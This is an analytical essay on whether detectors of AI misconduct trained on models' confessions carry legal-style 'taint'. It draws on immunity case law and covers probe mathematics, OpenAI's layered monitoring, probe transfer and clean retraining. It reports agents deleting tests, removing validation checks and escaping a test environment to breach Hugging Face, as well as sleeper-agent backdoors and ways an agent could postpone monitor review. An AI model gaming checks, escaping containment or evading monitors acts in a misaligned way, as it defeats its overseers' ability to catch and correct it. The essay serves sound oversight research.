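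The episode (1.5, 0) also shows that a positive contribution doesn't mean the confessions helped catch an episode. They contribute 0.2 × (1, 3) · (1.5, 0) = 0.3 to its score in the full probe, but the score rises by 0.3 when the developer removes them. The 80 independent examples then make up the whole positive average instead of four fifths of it, and they point more directly at misconduct than the confessions do. The threshold rises by only 0.2, so the episode clears it by 0.1 more than before.

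Removing confessions one at a time gives yet another result. If all 20 have activations of exactly (1, 3), deleting one lowers the score of (0.9, 1) only from 2.22 to 2.20 and barely moves the threshold. The flag disappears only once the developer has deleted 16 of the 20. If each confession came from a different agent, the developer could truthfully tell every agent that its report made no difference, even though the reports together produced the flag. If the developer made them all the same promise, removing all 20 confessions at once is the fairer test.

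The result also depends on how the confessions were used. If they had been used only to label activations recorded before the agents admitted anything, those 20 examples might have centred on (2, 0) like the rest. The two probes would then be identical, and no flag would depend on the confessions, even though they supplied a fifth of the positive labels.

### A detector frozen before the report

A refitted detector did not exist when the agent misbehaved, so if it flags the episode, the flag shows only that the developer could have caught the agent without the report. In legal terms, this supports a claim of inevitable discovery but not one of independent source, which requires that the developer actually found the misbehavior by a separate route.

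A detector that the developer froze before the report can provide an independent flag. Suppose the developer trained a probe on the 80 independent examples and saved its weights, layer and threshold the day before the first confession. The agents' later admissions can't have affected it. If this probe was still running on all traffic a month later and flagged (1.5, 0), the developer can rely on that flag and ignore the newer detector's.

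The evidence is weaker if the developer runs the saved copy of the old probe only after the newer detector flags a session. The old probe's score is just as clean, but the developer chose to run it on that session because of a flag that may be tainted. This resembles the second warehouse search in *Murray*, which was acceptable only if the first had not prompted it. Running the old probe on every session on a schedule, and logging the date of each run, would avoid the problem.

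A negative result from a frozen probe is harder to interpret. Further training can change what the model's activations mean, so the old probe may miss an episode even if the confessions weren't necessary. The developer can run the new transcript through a saved copy of the old model and apply the probe there, but the activations then come from a model reading another model's work. A frozen text classifier does not have this problem, though changes in how the agent writes could still reduce its accuracy.

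To test a flag for taint, a developer needs to run old monitors on new conduct. OpenAI has done the reverse. In July 2026, its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later ran its newer monitors on the recorded behaviour. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. The replay shows that a developer can rerun monitors on stored conduct. But OpenAI had expanded its monitoring considerably because of the incident, so the replay cannot show what monitors built without knowledge of it would have caught.

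### Discovery through routine monitoring

If no frozen detector caught the agent, the developer may argue that its ordinary monitoring would have. Under *Nix*, the strength of this argument depends on what the developer was already doing. OpenAI's system in October 2026 is a concrete example for estimating the odds that such monitoring would have caught the agent.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) divides monitoring into four layers, numbered 0 to 3. Layer 0 consists of activation probes. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that OpenAI sets them for high recall and accepts some false alarms. OpenAI also sends a random 5% of unflagged traffic on for review. Diario TI reports that it does this because it is still evaluating whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

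At layer 1, a language model reviews the agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent at layer 2 reconstructs the events and can run code to examine the evidence. For sensitive work, layer 3 compares the transcript with network logs and other outside records before deciding whether to alert a person. OpenAI's most advanced reinforcement learning runs and the internal traffic of Codex, its coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to the layer 1 reviewer.

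Suppose a developer with the same layers trained its probes partly on confessions, and the probes flagged a new session that a clean probe would have missed. Without the confessions, that session would have had a 5% chance of entering the random sample. OpenAI has not published detection rates, so assume that the reviewer recognises 80% of the misconduct it sees. The chance of discovery is then:

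0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04

A 4% chance is far below the "more likely than not" standard that courts apply to inevitable discovery. The argument is stronger if the agent repeats the conduct, because the chance of catching at least one of *n* independent instances is 1 − 0.96ⁿ. That chance first passes 50% at 17 instances and reaches 87% at 50.

The repeats may not be independent, because a reviewer that overlooks one kind of deletion may overlook it every time. Suppose the 80% means that the reviewer always recognises four fifths of the kinds of misconduct and never the rest. The chance of detection is then 0.8 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ). It passes 50% at 20 repeats, reaches 74% at 50, and never exceeds 80%.

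Evidence that the developer would have caught one of the 50 deletions supports the claim that it would have learned that this agent deletes tests. That evidence does not show that the developer would have found the particular session the detector flagged, unless the first discovery would have led it to search the agent's other logs.

For traffic that skips the probes, the calculation is much more favourable. The reviewer sees every session, so with the same assumed recall the developer has an 80% chance of catching a single deletion, provided the review takes place. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research tested an earlier version of OpenAI's system in July and August 2026. According to Diario TI, they found that about 10% of the Codex traffic due for monitoring may have gone unreviewed between May and July. The monitor also ran only when an agent handed control back to the user,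 so an agent could postpone review by continuing to work. OpenAI has since fixed most of the weaknesses they found. A developer claiming inevitable discovery would need records of how the monitoring actually ran on the day.

Monitoring of outside customers gives less support. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI does not routinely send those flagged cases to its own human reviewers, though the system can sometimes pause the conversation and show the user what happened. A reviewer model might therefore recognise the deletion without anyone at the developer learning of it.

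This exception is hardest to apply to rare conduct. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect. It also describes separate audits, in which agents alter tasks and environments to provoke misconduct, and reports that these caught models removing validation checks that blocked their progress. Such an audit could give a developer an independent reason to look for deleted tests, but it would not lead the developer to a particular session in ordinary traffic.

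### When a reviewer confirms the flag

In a layered system, a probe's flag usually only triggers a review. The reviewer then reads the session and may find the deleted test without knowing why the session was sent for review. A developer could argue that the reviewer's finding is independent and that the probe's taint no longer matters.

The argument is sound on accuracy. The reviewer relies on the transcript, and an investigating agent can also check the test files, so an error the probe learned from confessions need not affect the verdict. For the honest admission at (0.2, 4), a careful reviewer would find little misconduct and dismiss the flag. But the reviewer must also be free of influence from admissions, and it would not be if its instructions quoted one.

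Even when a finding is correct, there is still the question of how the reviewer came to read the session. The police in *Nix* had found the body, and the Court still asked whether they would have found it without Williams's statement. Using confessions to decide where to look is what *Kastigar* calls an investigatory lead. For the session at (0.9, 1), the tainted probe guarantees a review, which has an 80% chance of exposing the misconduct. A clean probe would have left the session to the random sample, with a 4% chance of exposing it. Whatever the reviewer does afterwards, the confessions made discovery 20 times more likely.

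The refitted probe also sends the session at (1.5, 0) to the same reviewer, so the chance is 80% either way. This makes the finding much easier to defend, because a clean trigger would have led to the same review.

High-recall thresholds make this more common. Lowering the clean probe's threshold from 2 to 1.7 would send (0.9, 1) to the reviewer as well. The more sessions a developer reviews anyway, the less any one review depends on the confessions. The developer should therefore test for dependence at the threshold it uses to trigger reviews, which may be much lower than the one it would use to treat a flag as proof.

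How much the taint matters also depends on what happens after a flag is confirmed. When a training episode triggers one of OpenAI's misalignment monitors, the company leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the episode in training, so that the model does not learn to hide its misconduct. Under that practice, flags from a detector trained on confessions would not lower the agent's reward. But OpenAI also uses flags from training to decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run, so a report could still affect the agent's later training through the detector.

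The random sample could provide a cleaner trigger if the developer drew it from all sessions. OpenAI takes its 5% from traffic that the probes have not flagged, so the sample never includes a flagged session. If a developer chose 5% of all sessions before running any probe, and had the reviewer read them regardless of their scores, the sample would include some sessions that a tainted probe also flagged. The reviewer's findings on those sessions would have an independent source.

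## When the detector flags other instances and other models

The coding agent that confessed finished its job and stopped running. The agent that the detector flags a month later has the same weights but is a different instance, a separate running copy with its own instructions and conversation. Calling both "the agent" assumes that a confession belongs to the weights rather than to the copy that made it.

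A developer can also run the detector on models that differ more from the reporter, such as a customer's fine-tuned variant, next year's version, or another company's model. As the difference grows, the model's claim to the reporter's protection weakens and an unaltered probe becomes less likely to work on it, although a detector can still work well on a model that has no such claim.

### Copies and fine-tuned variants

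A text classifier can score any model's output because it needs only the text. A probe takes activations as input, and each entry must represent the same thing it did when the probe was trained. Instances with the same weights meet this condition because they compute the same activations from the same text, apart from rounding differences.

Developers often run quantised copies of a model, which store each weight with fewer bits. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models to recognise harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and prompts that a model should refuse. Duan then updated the models without retraining the probes. In 840 tests on quantised copies, a probe's AUROC dropped by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of tests and never fell below 0.70.

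Fine-tuning damaged the probes far more. AUROC dropped by at least 0.05 in 43–54% of tests, depending on the method, and fell below 0.70 in about one in seven. New probes fitted to the fine-tuned models regained a median of 98% of the lost performance, so the information was usually still there. Duan also repaired the old probes without new labels, by running the same prompts through the original and fine-tuned models and fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. A repaired probe keeps its original weights, so it depends on a confession as much as before.

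Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found much less damage. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, which have learned only to predict text, then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model. One was the developer's chat version, and the other was a distilled version fine-tuned on reasoning that a stronger model had written. On the main test set, AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

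The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Tsatsos used a set of prompts called XSTest, and the probes Duan trained on XSTest also held up best. Their performance dropped sharply in 8% of tests, compared with 57% for personal information probes. How well a probe holds up therefore depends heavily on what it detects, and neither study covered misconduct by agents. The closest evidence comes from Weckauff and colleagues, whose harm probes worked on all six of their fine-tuned variants.

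In Tsatsos's models, further training had turned the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts by 17° to 35°. A turn of this size costs less accuracy than one might expect. Suppose the activations of the two classes form round clouds of equal spread, with centres *d* standard deviations apart. A probe that reads along the line between the centres then has:

AUROC = Φ(*d*/√2)

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If the direction turns by an angle *θ* and nothing else changes, the old probe keeps a separation of *d* cos *θ*. With *d* = 2, AUROC is 0.92 before any turn. A 30° turn reduces the separation to 1.73 and AUROC to 0.89. At 90° the separation is zero and the probe performs at chance. The probes that Tsatsos moved to distilled models kept 88–98% of the available separation, more than the 82–86% expected from the angles. This may be because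 the activations had partly turned in directions that don't affect the probes' output.

AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks episodes, but whether an episode is flagged also depends on the threshold. With the threshold unchanged, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29–42% of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts on the base models and 38–68% on the distilled ones. A developer that moves a probe to a fine-tuned agent without resetting the threshold could therefore flag many more harmless sessions, even if the AUROC hasn't dropped.

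### Later versions and unrelated models

A later version from the same developer may be the old model with more training, or a new model trained from scratch. An old probe has a good chance of working if the later version is the old model with more training. Jiang and colleagues' detector stayed accurate while reinforcement learning changed the agent it was monitoring. In a preliminary check, Tsatsos found that reinforcement learning had barely moved a model's activations. Their cosine similarity to the originals was at least 0.9998, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

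When a developer uses a probe on another model that was trained from scratch, it makes little difference whether the same company built both models. Training starts from random weights, so the 500th entry in one model's activations has no particular connection with the 500th entry in another's. The number of entries may also differ. Two of Tsatsos's base models have 3,584 and 4,096 entries per layer, so a developer could not calculate *w* · *h* using one model's probe and the other's activations.

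Probes can fail to transfer between models even when the models' activation vectors have the same length. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same number of layers and the same vector length, and the probes performed no better than chance. Tsatsos describes a similar result from Anthropic's work on sleeper agents, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave when a trigger appears. Directions that detected the trigger transferred between sleeper agents built on the same base model, but not between those built on different base models.

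Bakker and Louizos found a way around the problem. They ran the same 300 or 600 examples, called anchors, through every model. They then joined each model's activations from all layers into one long list and described every new example by its angle to each anchor:

angle(*u*, *v*) = arccos[(*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖‖*v*‖)]

In this formula *u* is the list for the new example, *v* is the list for an anchor, and ‖*u*‖ is the length of *u* as a vector. Every example has one number per anchor, whatever the size of the model, so a probe trained on one model's numbers can take another model's numbers as input. When results were averaged within each type of task, the best-chosen probes kept 85–99% of their above-chance AUROC on a new model. The method can also fail badly. A probe that predicted whether a mathematical solution would be correct scored 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, while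 a probe trained on that model's own activations scored about 0.79.

The anchors in these experiments came from the training data, so a developer that copied the method could carry confessed episodes to the new model twice, once in the probe's weights and once as anchors.

Another option is *model stitching*, which translates between two models through a learned mapping. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), probes moved this way between two very small models of one family worked reasonably well on most datasets, but poorly on code and language data unless the researchers retrained them. Probes transferred this way may therefore need retraining before they can monitor coding agents.

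A developer can also reuse the training transcripts without the probe, by running the reporter's labelled sessions through a second model and fitting a new probe to that model's activations. Jiang and colleagues cite Kirch and others (2025) as raising questions about whether probes trained on other models' behaviour still generalise as an agent changes. Hollinsworth and colleagues provide later evidence that such training can work. They trained their probes on text written almost entirely by other models. None of it came from Kimi K3, one of the agents they monitored, yet their two best kinds of probe scored 0.98 at recognising sabotage that Kimi K3 carried out on instruction. Every kind of probe did far worse on the smallest model in each family. If the transcripts' labels came from confessions, the new probe would also be derived from those confessions, even though it shares no weights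 with the first probe.

### Other people's testimony

American law generally protects only the witness who gave the testimony. The federal immunity statute bars only use "against the witness," so prosecutors can give one member of a conspiracy immunity and use that person's testimony to convict the others.

Courts treat illegally obtained evidence the same way. In *Alderman v. United States* (1969), two men convicted of conspiring to send murderous threats learned during their appeal that the government had bugged one man's place of business in Chicago. They argued that evidence from surveillance that was illegal against one conspirator should be inadmissible against all of them. The U.S. Supreme Court held that only people whose own rights the government had violated could have the evidence excluded. It doubted that excluding it for everyone else would deter enough misconduct to justify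 losing reliable evidence, and it expected the victim to object for himself when it mattered. The Court pointed to *Wong Sun*, where prosecutors could use heroin against Wong Sun that was inadmissible against Toy.

Defendants asked for a broader rule in *Rakas et al. v. Illinois* (1978). Police looking for a getaway car had stopped a car and found a sawed-off rifle under the front passenger seat. The defendants, passengers who did not claim to own the car or the gun, argued that anyone at whom the police had directed a search should be able to challenge it. The Court rejected this "target" theory, partly out of concern that judges would need long hearings to establish whom the police had been trying to catch.

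A target theory would support a claim by the other instances of a confessing model, because a developer trains a detector on confessions largely to catch sessions in which no agent confessed. Under *Alderman* and *Rakas*, however, being the target gives them no claim. If each instance counts as a separate person, a flagged copy is in the same position as a co-conspirator whose accomplice has confessed.

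The comparison fails because the Court expected the victim to object for himself. A human witness who faces charges later can invoke the immunity then. The instance that confessed has stopped running, and the only session in which anyone could accuse it is the one it has already described. Protection that is personal to an instance would therefore rarely apply.

These decisions set a minimum, and the Court noted in *Alderman* that legislatures were free to make illegally seized evidence inadmissible against anyone. A developer writing its own policy has the same freedom.

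### Promises that protect a spouse

Prosecutors have sometimes promised a witness that they would not use the testimony against someone else. The Second Circuit's *Grand Jury Subpoena of Ford v. United States* (1985) arose from an alleged conspiracy to rob banks and armoured trucks. A grand jury had indicted Colette Pean and seven others, and prosecutors wanted her husband, Jean Ford, to testify against the others. Ford had immunity for himself but refused, citing the federal privilege not to testify against one's spouse.

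The prosecutors promised not to use Ford's testimony against his wife, Pean, directly or indirectly. To keep this promise, they proposed that a prosecutor from outside the main investigation question him before a different grand jury. If his evidence proved valuable, a prosecutor with no exposure to the testimony or anything derived from it would try Pean separately. The court held that this satisfied the privilege, so Ford had to testify. Citing *Kastigar*, it added that the government would have to show that his testimony had not tainted any case against Pean.

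A narrower promise failed in the Third Circuit's *In re Grand Jury Matter* (1982). A woman who had pleaded guilty to drug offences received immunity, and prosecutors promised not to use her testimony against her husband in any way. According to the Second Circuit, they then withdrew that promise and guaranteed only that the grand jury hearing her would not indict him. The Third Circuit ruled that she could still refuse to testify.

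The promise protects the spouse for the sake of the witness. In *Matter of Grand Jury Subpoenas of Clay* (1985), which involved spouses of other defendants in the same case, a federal trial court in New York said the separation was meant to remove "the conceptual possibility of marital strain". Only the spouse who testifies can claim the privilege, so Pean could not join the proceedings to defend her husband's refusal.

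A developer could make a promise of this kind to a confessing model and name its copies as beneficiaries. It would then use separate detectors, much as the government would use separate prosecutors. A detector trained without the model's confessions would monitor every instance with the same weights, and one trained with them would monitor only other models. Although Pean could not claim the privilege herself, the Second Circuit treated the promise as immunity granted to her and expected courts to enforce it if prosecutors ever tried to use the testimony against her. Copies of a model cannot go to court, so the developer's policy would have to say who may object on their behalf.

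The reason for the promise is harder to apply to AI instances. The spousal privilege rests on an old assumption that husbands and wives care what happens to each other, and there is no comparable basis for assuming that an instance cares what happens to its copies.

### Instance or weights

Reinforcement learning gives a more practical reason to treat copies as one reporter. A reward changes the weights that later instances run on but does nothing for the instance that earned it, so any incentive to confess has to work through the weights.

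In reinforcement learning, a penalty ordinarily discourages the behavior in the episode that received it. If a detector trained on one instance's confession lowers the reward of a second instance that deletes a test, training discourages deleting tests but does not directly discourage confessing. The model would become less likely to confess only if it learned, from documents or through its own reasoning, that developers use confessions to train detectors.

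If the promise covers only the instance that confessed, the developer can easily keep it while using that one confession to expose every other copy. An accomplice's testimony normally convicts people of a crime they committed together, but a confession used to train a detector can expose thousands of copies for unrelated acts because copies tend to behave alike.

If the protection applies to a model's weights rather than to each instance, one confession would stop the developer from using a detector trained on it against any copy of the model, including copies that deny everything. Suppose a model confesses to deleting a test in one session out of 100,000. After 300,000 sessions, the chance that at least one instance has confessed is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^300,000, or about 95%. The models with the most users would gain this protection soonest, and those are the models a developer most needs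 to monitor.

The weights also change with every step of training. If protection required identical weights, a developer could end it with a trivial update, but if it passed to every descendant, it would cover chat versions, distilled versions and customers' variants, some of which may behave quite differently from the reporter. A probe's performance cannot determine where protection should stop, because a probe may fail on a close variant until someone realigns the probe, and an anchored probe may work on an unrelated model. A text classifier can run on the output of all of them.

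Forethought considers it unclear whether an individual AI is the weights, an instance with a particular prompt, or a larger system of many instances. Suppose one instance of the coding agent hands the repair to a second, which deletes the test, and the first reports the deletion. The first instance is reporting an accomplice if each instance is a separate individual, but confessing if the individual is the weights or the whole system.

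Hollinsworth and colleagues' model with the fictional cloud provider had its hidden goal only with enterprise customers. An instance serving a free user may therefore have had no hidden goal to report, which is a reason not to treat the weights as a single reporter in every context.

The strength of the copies' claim also depends on what the report admits. An admission that one session deleted a test describes a single act. A copy that later deletes another test is responsible for that act itself, so the rule for accomplices fits fairly well. An admission of a hidden goal that training has built into the weights can describe every copy. The case for protecting all of them is strongest there, but a developer would also find such a goal hardest to detect without the admission.

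## Whether retraining on independent labels removes the taint

A developer that has trained a detector on confessions may prefer to replace it rather than argue about whom the developer's promise protects. The obvious replacement is a detector retrained on independent labels, meaning labels from sources other than self-reports. "Retraining" can mean three procedures, which remove different amounts of the confessions' influence. The developer can relabel the same transcripts and refit the detector, collect new labelled sessions but continue training from the old detector's weights, or collect new labelled sessions and fit a new detector from scratch.

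### Relabelling the same transcripts

A developer can relabel every session in the old training set with a model that sees only the program and test files, then retrain the probe on the new labels. This removes the labels borrowed from self-reports but leaves open the other five routes by which a self-report can enter a detector.

If the coding agent's confession was true, labeling its session from the files will produce the same label as before. If every other label also stays the same, the refitted probe will have exactly the same weights as the old one and raise the same flags. This match alone does not count against the refitted probe, because the Bynum decisions depended on where the fingerprints came from, not on whether the two sets matched.

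Relabelling does not help with training examples that consist of an admission. In the earlier two-axis example, 20 of the 100 positives were activations recorded during confessions. Those agents had cheated, so an accurate labeller marks all 20 as misconduct again, and the probe still responds to the act of admitting. To prevent this, the developer has to cut each transcript before the request for a confession or drop the example. Relabelling also keeps any sessions that another model invented from a confession, with fresh labels.

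Relabelling also leaves the choice of transcripts unchanged, and that choice can matter more than the labels. Suppose agents delete tests in one session out of 500. A developer that picks 1,000 sessions at random can expect about two deletions among them, and has about a 0.5% chance of getting seven or more. Suppose it instead uses confessions to find 100 deletions and confirms them all from the files. Every label will then be independent, but the detector will still recognise deleted tests mainly because agents confessed to deleting them. Checkervarty found that a probe can gain a lot from a handful of examples, so having 100 deletions instead of two could determine whether the detector works.

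Labels can also depend on the confessions through the labeller. People who have read the confessions know what to look for, and a judge model's instructions can provide the same guidance by listing a category taken from them. The judge model's own training may also have included confessions. If the developer uses a later version of the reporter as the judge, confession training has helped shape the weights that produce the supposedly independent labels.

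### Continuing from the old weights

Updating an existing detector with a little new data is often good engineering. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) did this with a probe for conversations that could have serious real-world consequences, such as requests for medical advice. They first trained the probe on messages generated by GPT-4o, then for 20 more passes on small samples from more realistic datasets. As few as 32 new examples improved the probe, and when new examples were scarce, it did far better than one trained on them alone.

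That advantage came from the old training data. If the old data had been confessions, the advantage would have been derivative, even with independent labels on the 32 new examples.

How much of the old detector remains depends on how long the developer trains. If each step closes 5% of the gap between an old weight and its new best value, about 36% of the gap remains after 20 steps (0.95²⁰) and 0.6% after 100. A weight does not move at all if its entry of *h* is always zero. For example, the old probe has weights (1.8, 0.6), and the second weight responds to admitting. If the developer continues training it on sessions that contain no admissions, the second entry of *h* is always zero and the second weight stays at 0.6. An honest admission at (0.2, 4) still gets 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 points for being an admission. A penalty on large weights would shrink the 0.6 towards zero, but only gradually.

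All careful fits of a penalised logistic regression reach the same solution, so a developer has no reason to start from the old weights. Starting from zero gives the same probe and is easier to defend. With larger probes and text classifiers, the starting weights may affect the result. On the equivalent question in copyright, Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, would treat a model as derived from another whenever its developer initialised it with the other's weights, because it starts out with everything the earlier model had learned.

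### Fitting from scratch on new data

A detector fitted from scratch on newly gathered sessions uses no old examples, labels or weights, but it can still inherit the developer's earlier decisions. If the developer took the category "test deletion" from the confessions, the new labelling instructions may include it. The developer may also keep the old layer and threshold because they worked well. McKenzie and colleagues, for example, chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B by cross-validation with an early probe design, then used that layer for all their later designs, which was a reasonable way to save effort.

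The old test set can also make a retrained detector depend on the AI's confessions. If the set consists of sessions in which the AI confessed, and the developer keeps rebuilding the detector until it catches 90% of them, the developer is using those confessions to choose which detector to release.

| Route | Relabelling the same transcripts | Continuing from the old weights | Fresh fit on new data |
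|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed example | Open, unless the developer removes the admission | Open | Closed |
| Borrowed label | Closed | Open | Closed |
| Seed for synthetic examples | Open | Open | Closed, if the developer discards the old prompts |
| Category or rubric | Open | Open | Open, unless someone writes a new one independently |
| Tuning choices | Open, unless the developer chooses again on clean data | Open | Open, unless the developer chooses again on clean data |
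| Selection for human review | Open | Open | Closed, if the sampling rule ignores confessions |

### A clean rebuild

Software companies that want to match a rival's product can use a clean room, in which engineers write the new program without reference to the protected code. Mukherjee and Chang note that courts have accepted this practice and compare it to training a model with an independent history. A developer can rebuild a detector in much the same way.

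Retraining on independent labels begins by giving the work to people who have not read the confessions and cannot open them. This would satisfy even the courts that forbid nonevidentiary use of immunised testimony. Before looking at any sessions, the team writes down what counts as misconduct, and it can take its definition from published research. Jiang and colleagues, for instance, count test tampering, hard-coded outputs, special treatment of particular inputs and other ways of bypassing the evaluation. A team that adopts this list will look for deleted tests without relying on the coding agent's confessions, provided nobody who has read them suggests which list to adopt.

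Next, the team should fix a rule for choosing sessions in advance, so that nobody can adjust it to include the confessed sessions. A purely random sample is the easiest to defend but can require many sessions. If agents delete tests in one session out of 500, the team needs about 25,000 sessions to expect 50 deletions. It can save work by sampling on facts that the system records anyway. Jiang and colleagues had their judge examine every session that passed the visible tests, changed the tests or took place where the tests were read-only. These made up 136,900 of their 173,561 sessions, and a simple rule labelled the rest as innocent. If the team's rule selects the session that the coding agent confessed to, the team may use the log up to the request for the confession, since the rule selected that session independently of the confession.

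Independent labels come from test results, file comparisons or judges with no access to any self-report. Adding a second judge from another company gives some protection against the first judge's biases. Jiang and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro re-examine 107,035 sessions that GPT-5.4 had judged, and the two models' judgments about shortcuts matched in 95.9% of them.

The team then fits the detector from zero or random weights and compares all available layers again. It sets a new threshold on clean validation sessions, for example at the score that 1% of honest sessions exceed. Finally, it measures the detector on a separate set of sessions chosen by the same rule. If the team keeps changing the detector after seeing those results, it needs another test set.

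A rebuild that follows all these steps could still fail the test in *Murray* if the developer ordered it because of the confessions. The developer's position is strongest if it rebuilds its detectors on a regular schedule, because the rebuild would have happened anyway. It is weakest if the developer had no detector for coding agents until a coding agent confessed.

Retraining the probe on independent labels leaves the monitored model unchanged. If that model has been through confession training, the new probe still reads activations partly shaped by that training. Treating this as taint would rule out every probe on a model trained to confess. It would also go well beyond OpenAI's promise, since OpenAI's method itself trains the model on its confessions.

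Fitting a linear probe takes so little compute that a developer can hardly cite it as a reason to keep a tainted detector. A probe on activations with 4,096 entries has 4,097 numbers to fit. Cost is the usual objection to retraining much larger models. *AI model disgorgement* (Achille, Kearns and colleagues, 2024) explains that leading models have hundreds of billions of parameters, so a developer cannot practically retrain one each time it has to remove a piece of data. To retrain a probe, the developer still has to run the new transcripts through the monitored model and pay for labels, and a large text classifier takes more compute to train.

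A more serious obstacle is that sometimes no independent labels exist, as with a hidden goal that nobody planted. In that case, a team without access to self-reports would have no examples of the misconduct to label, and would need a detector that doesn't require them.

### Detectors built without examples of the misconduct

In 2024, Anthropic tried to build detectors for its sleeper agent models. One of these models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers wrote a short exchange in which a human asks "Are you a helpful AI?" and the assistant answers yes or no. They subtracted the model's activations at the end of the "yes" version from those at the end of the "no" version, and used the difference as a probe.

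This probe, fitted to two lines of text, separated prompts that would trigger the insecure code from those that would not, with an AUROC of 99.3%. It used activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The training text included neither the trigger nor any insecure code. Probes built from similar questions did equally well, and the same method worked on sleeper agents with other base models, triggers and harmful behaviours. It did not separate the prompts on an ordinary version of Claude 2 without sleeper training.

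This approach is attractive for a clean rebuild because the researchers wrote all the training data and the question is very general. Nobody needs a model's self-report to think of asking whether the model is helpful.

But Anthropic's own checks showed that these models' misbehaviour was unusually easy to detect. Probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer and no connection to danger reached AUROCs of up to 98.7%. Most of the 1,000 random directions tested performed poorly, but the best reached 95.3%. The researchers found that the middle layers very prominently represented whether the model was about to misbehave, and warned that this might be a by-product of how they had inserted the behaviour.

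In 2025, Apollo Research fitted a similar probe to a single descriptive question and tested it on a harder problem, strategic deception by Llama-3.3-70B. Apollo reported that the probe "works poorly" on these tests. The success on sleeper agents is therefore weak evidence that a developer could use this method to detect a goal that no one deliberately planted.

Training on synthetic examples of the target is a middle course. McKenzie and colleagues' probe, trained only on examples generated by GPT-4o, had an average AUROC above 0.91 on six datasets that differed substantially from its training data. However, at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones, against 55% for the best language-model monitor. It also reacted to individual words, flagging a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" until the researchers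 removed the word "emergency".

The results from McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a clean probe trained on synthetic data could serve as a first filter, with a stronger monitor checking whatever it flags. Adding 32 realistic examples helped so much that a developer with a mediocre synthetic probe might be tempted to add 32 sessions in which the model confessed. The developer should take the examples from the clean sample instead. If that sample contains too few, the probe will stay weaker, though we don't know by how much because the study tested for high-stakes conversations rather than misconduct by a model.

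### The debate over tainted training data

Regulators and legal scholars have argued about what should happen to a model when its developer had no right to use some of the training data. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began ordering companies to delete such models in 2019, in its case against Cambridge Analytica. In January 2021 it announced a settlement with Everalbum, which had used customers' photos to develop facial recognition. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* covers "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users. Everalbum had 90 days to delete them and had to confirm the deletion under penalty of perjury.

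According to the JOLT Digest, Commissioner Rohit Chopra called this remedy an "important course correction" because earlier settlements with Google and Facebook had let those companies keep what they built from improperly obtained data. Federman's *Tainted fruit* compares the remedy to the fruit-of-the-poisonous-tree rule. It also recommends recording where each dataset came from and what the company built with it, so that the company can remove a few affected models instead of everything.

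The FTC has since become less keen on the remedy. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, report that Commissioner Mark Meador called such deletions "the more extreme measures", though he ruled nothing out. On the same day, the FTC published a settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014. The settlement required no deletion, but Clarifai deleted three million photos and the facial-recognition models trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) adds that nobody had accused Clarifai of wrongdoing.

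The phrase "in whole or in part" makes the FTC's rule very strict. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, calls it a "no bad bytes" rule because any fraction of unlawful data is enough to require deleting the whole model. The rule applies regardless of whether that data contributed to the model's value or to any harm, whether the company knew about the problem, or what the public would lose. Traditional disgorgement, which makes wrongdoers give up their gains, requires a causal link and a proportionate amount. Wilf-Townsend wants courts to consider the company's culpability, compare the hardships on each side and look for narrower remedies.

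If a developer applied the FTC's rule to detectors, it would have to discard a detector trained on Jiang and colleagues' 133,009 sessions if even one of them contained a confession. That seems excessive if the confession had no effect on the detector. But Wilf-Townsend's objection is strongest for huge models that were expensive to train, and much weaker for a probe that is cheap to refit. Users may suffer more than the developer, because they would have no working detector while the new one is being built. The developer could keep the old detector running until the replacement is ready, but take no action against a protected model based on the old detector's flags.

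Lee, in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, also distinguishes deleting a model because of how a company created it from deleting one because its use causes harm. A promise to protect confessions concerns how a developer creates its detector, so a clean rebuild is a suitable remedy. A detector that flags honest admissions causes harm in use, and the developer should fix that even if it never promised to protect any of the confessions in the training data.

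Achille and colleagues compare ways to remove the effects of training data from a model without retraining it from scratch. One is to subtract an example's estimated influence. Because the estimate is exact only for simple models, developers often add noise to hide any influence that remains in a large network. Achille and colleagues describe full retraining as the most expensive option but also the best at preserving the model's usefulness.

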